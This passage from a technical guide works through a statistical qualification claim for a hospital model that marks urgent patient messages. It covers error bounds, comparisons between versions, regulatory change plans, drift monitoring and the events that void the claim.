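A retrained model will change more answers. If one message in 500 loses its urgent mark, clinicians have 6,000 to read, which takes 100 hours instead of the 5,000 hours needed for a new test. The same total applies if none of the 6,000 was really urgent. If some were, the vendor can still calculate a bound, but it will be higher.

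The vendor should keep the version that clinicians originally tested and compare every later version with it. If the vendor compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can add up over ten updates without any single comparison looking bad. The method also assumes that the original bound still holds. If patients now write about different things than they did during the original test, the old version may perform worse than it did then, and the comparison will not reveal emergencies that both versions miss.

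A component that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to compare. TR 5469's example scheme allows such learning only where the component cannot affect a safety function.

Regulators have begun to approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. The vendor of the hospital model might get approval to retrain it every three months on recent messages and release only the versions that pass the comparison. Extending the model to a children's hospital would fall outside such a plan.

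### A qualification claim for the hospital model

Suppose clinicians have judged 300,000 random messages and found no missed emergencies. They may have overlooked some, so the vendor mixed known emergencies into the messages and found that the clinicians noticed at least 90% of them. Allowing for the 10% they might overlook raises the upper bound on the rate of missed emergencies from 1 to about 1.1 in 100,000 messages.

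The hospitals then need a way to notice when the claim stops being true. They know when the vendor sends a new version, but a change in the messages is harder to spot. The National Academies point out that systems often rely on a learned component to detect whether they are still operating within their intended conditions, and that this component also makes mistakes. For example, a program that counts messages by language may misidentify the language of short ones.

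The hospitals therefore also have clinicians judge 1,000 random messages a day, which takes about 17 hours of their time. If the failure rate is at the claimed limit, they should find about one missed emergency in 100 days. The chance of finding four or more in that period is only about 2%, so the hospitals treat four as an alarm. If the failure rate rose to ten times the limit, the alarm would come after about 40 days on average, and the model would have missed around 440 emergencies by then. Because of this delay, the hospitals also look each week for patients who needed emergency care soon after sending an unmarked message.

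The whole claim fits on a page:

| Element | Claim |
|---|---|
| Component | Version 7 of the message model, with the prompt, settings and serving software in use on 1 December 2026 |
| Purpose | To mark urgent messages so that a nurse sees them first |
| Failure | The model leaves a message unmarked, or gives no answer, although the message is urgent under the hospitals' rules of November 2026. False alarms are not failures, but the model may mark at most 12% of messages |
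| Operational profile | The 36.5 million messages that the hospitals received in the year to 30 November 2026, of which 0.1% were in language B |
| Evidence | 300,000 messages drawn at random from that year, with no missed emergency found |
| Bound and confidence | At most 1.1 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages, or about one a day, with 95% confidence. For language B alone, with only 300 messages tested, at most 1.1%. The evidence does not support a claim of one in a million |
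| Assumptions | Clinicians notice at least 90% of missed emergencies. Next year's messages resemble last year's. The vendor did not train the model on the test messages or use them to choose this version |
| Monitoring | Clinicians judge 1,000 random messages a day. The live system reruns 10,000 stored messages every night. The hospitals check emergency records weekly, and the share of marked messages and of each language monthly |
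| Events that void the claim | The vendor changes the model, prompt, settings or serving software without a successful comparison. A new hospital or patient group joins. The hospitals change their rules on urgency. Language B exceeds 0.2% of messages in any month. The model marks more than 12% of messages. Clinicians find four missed emergencies within 100 days |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027, even if nothing has changed |
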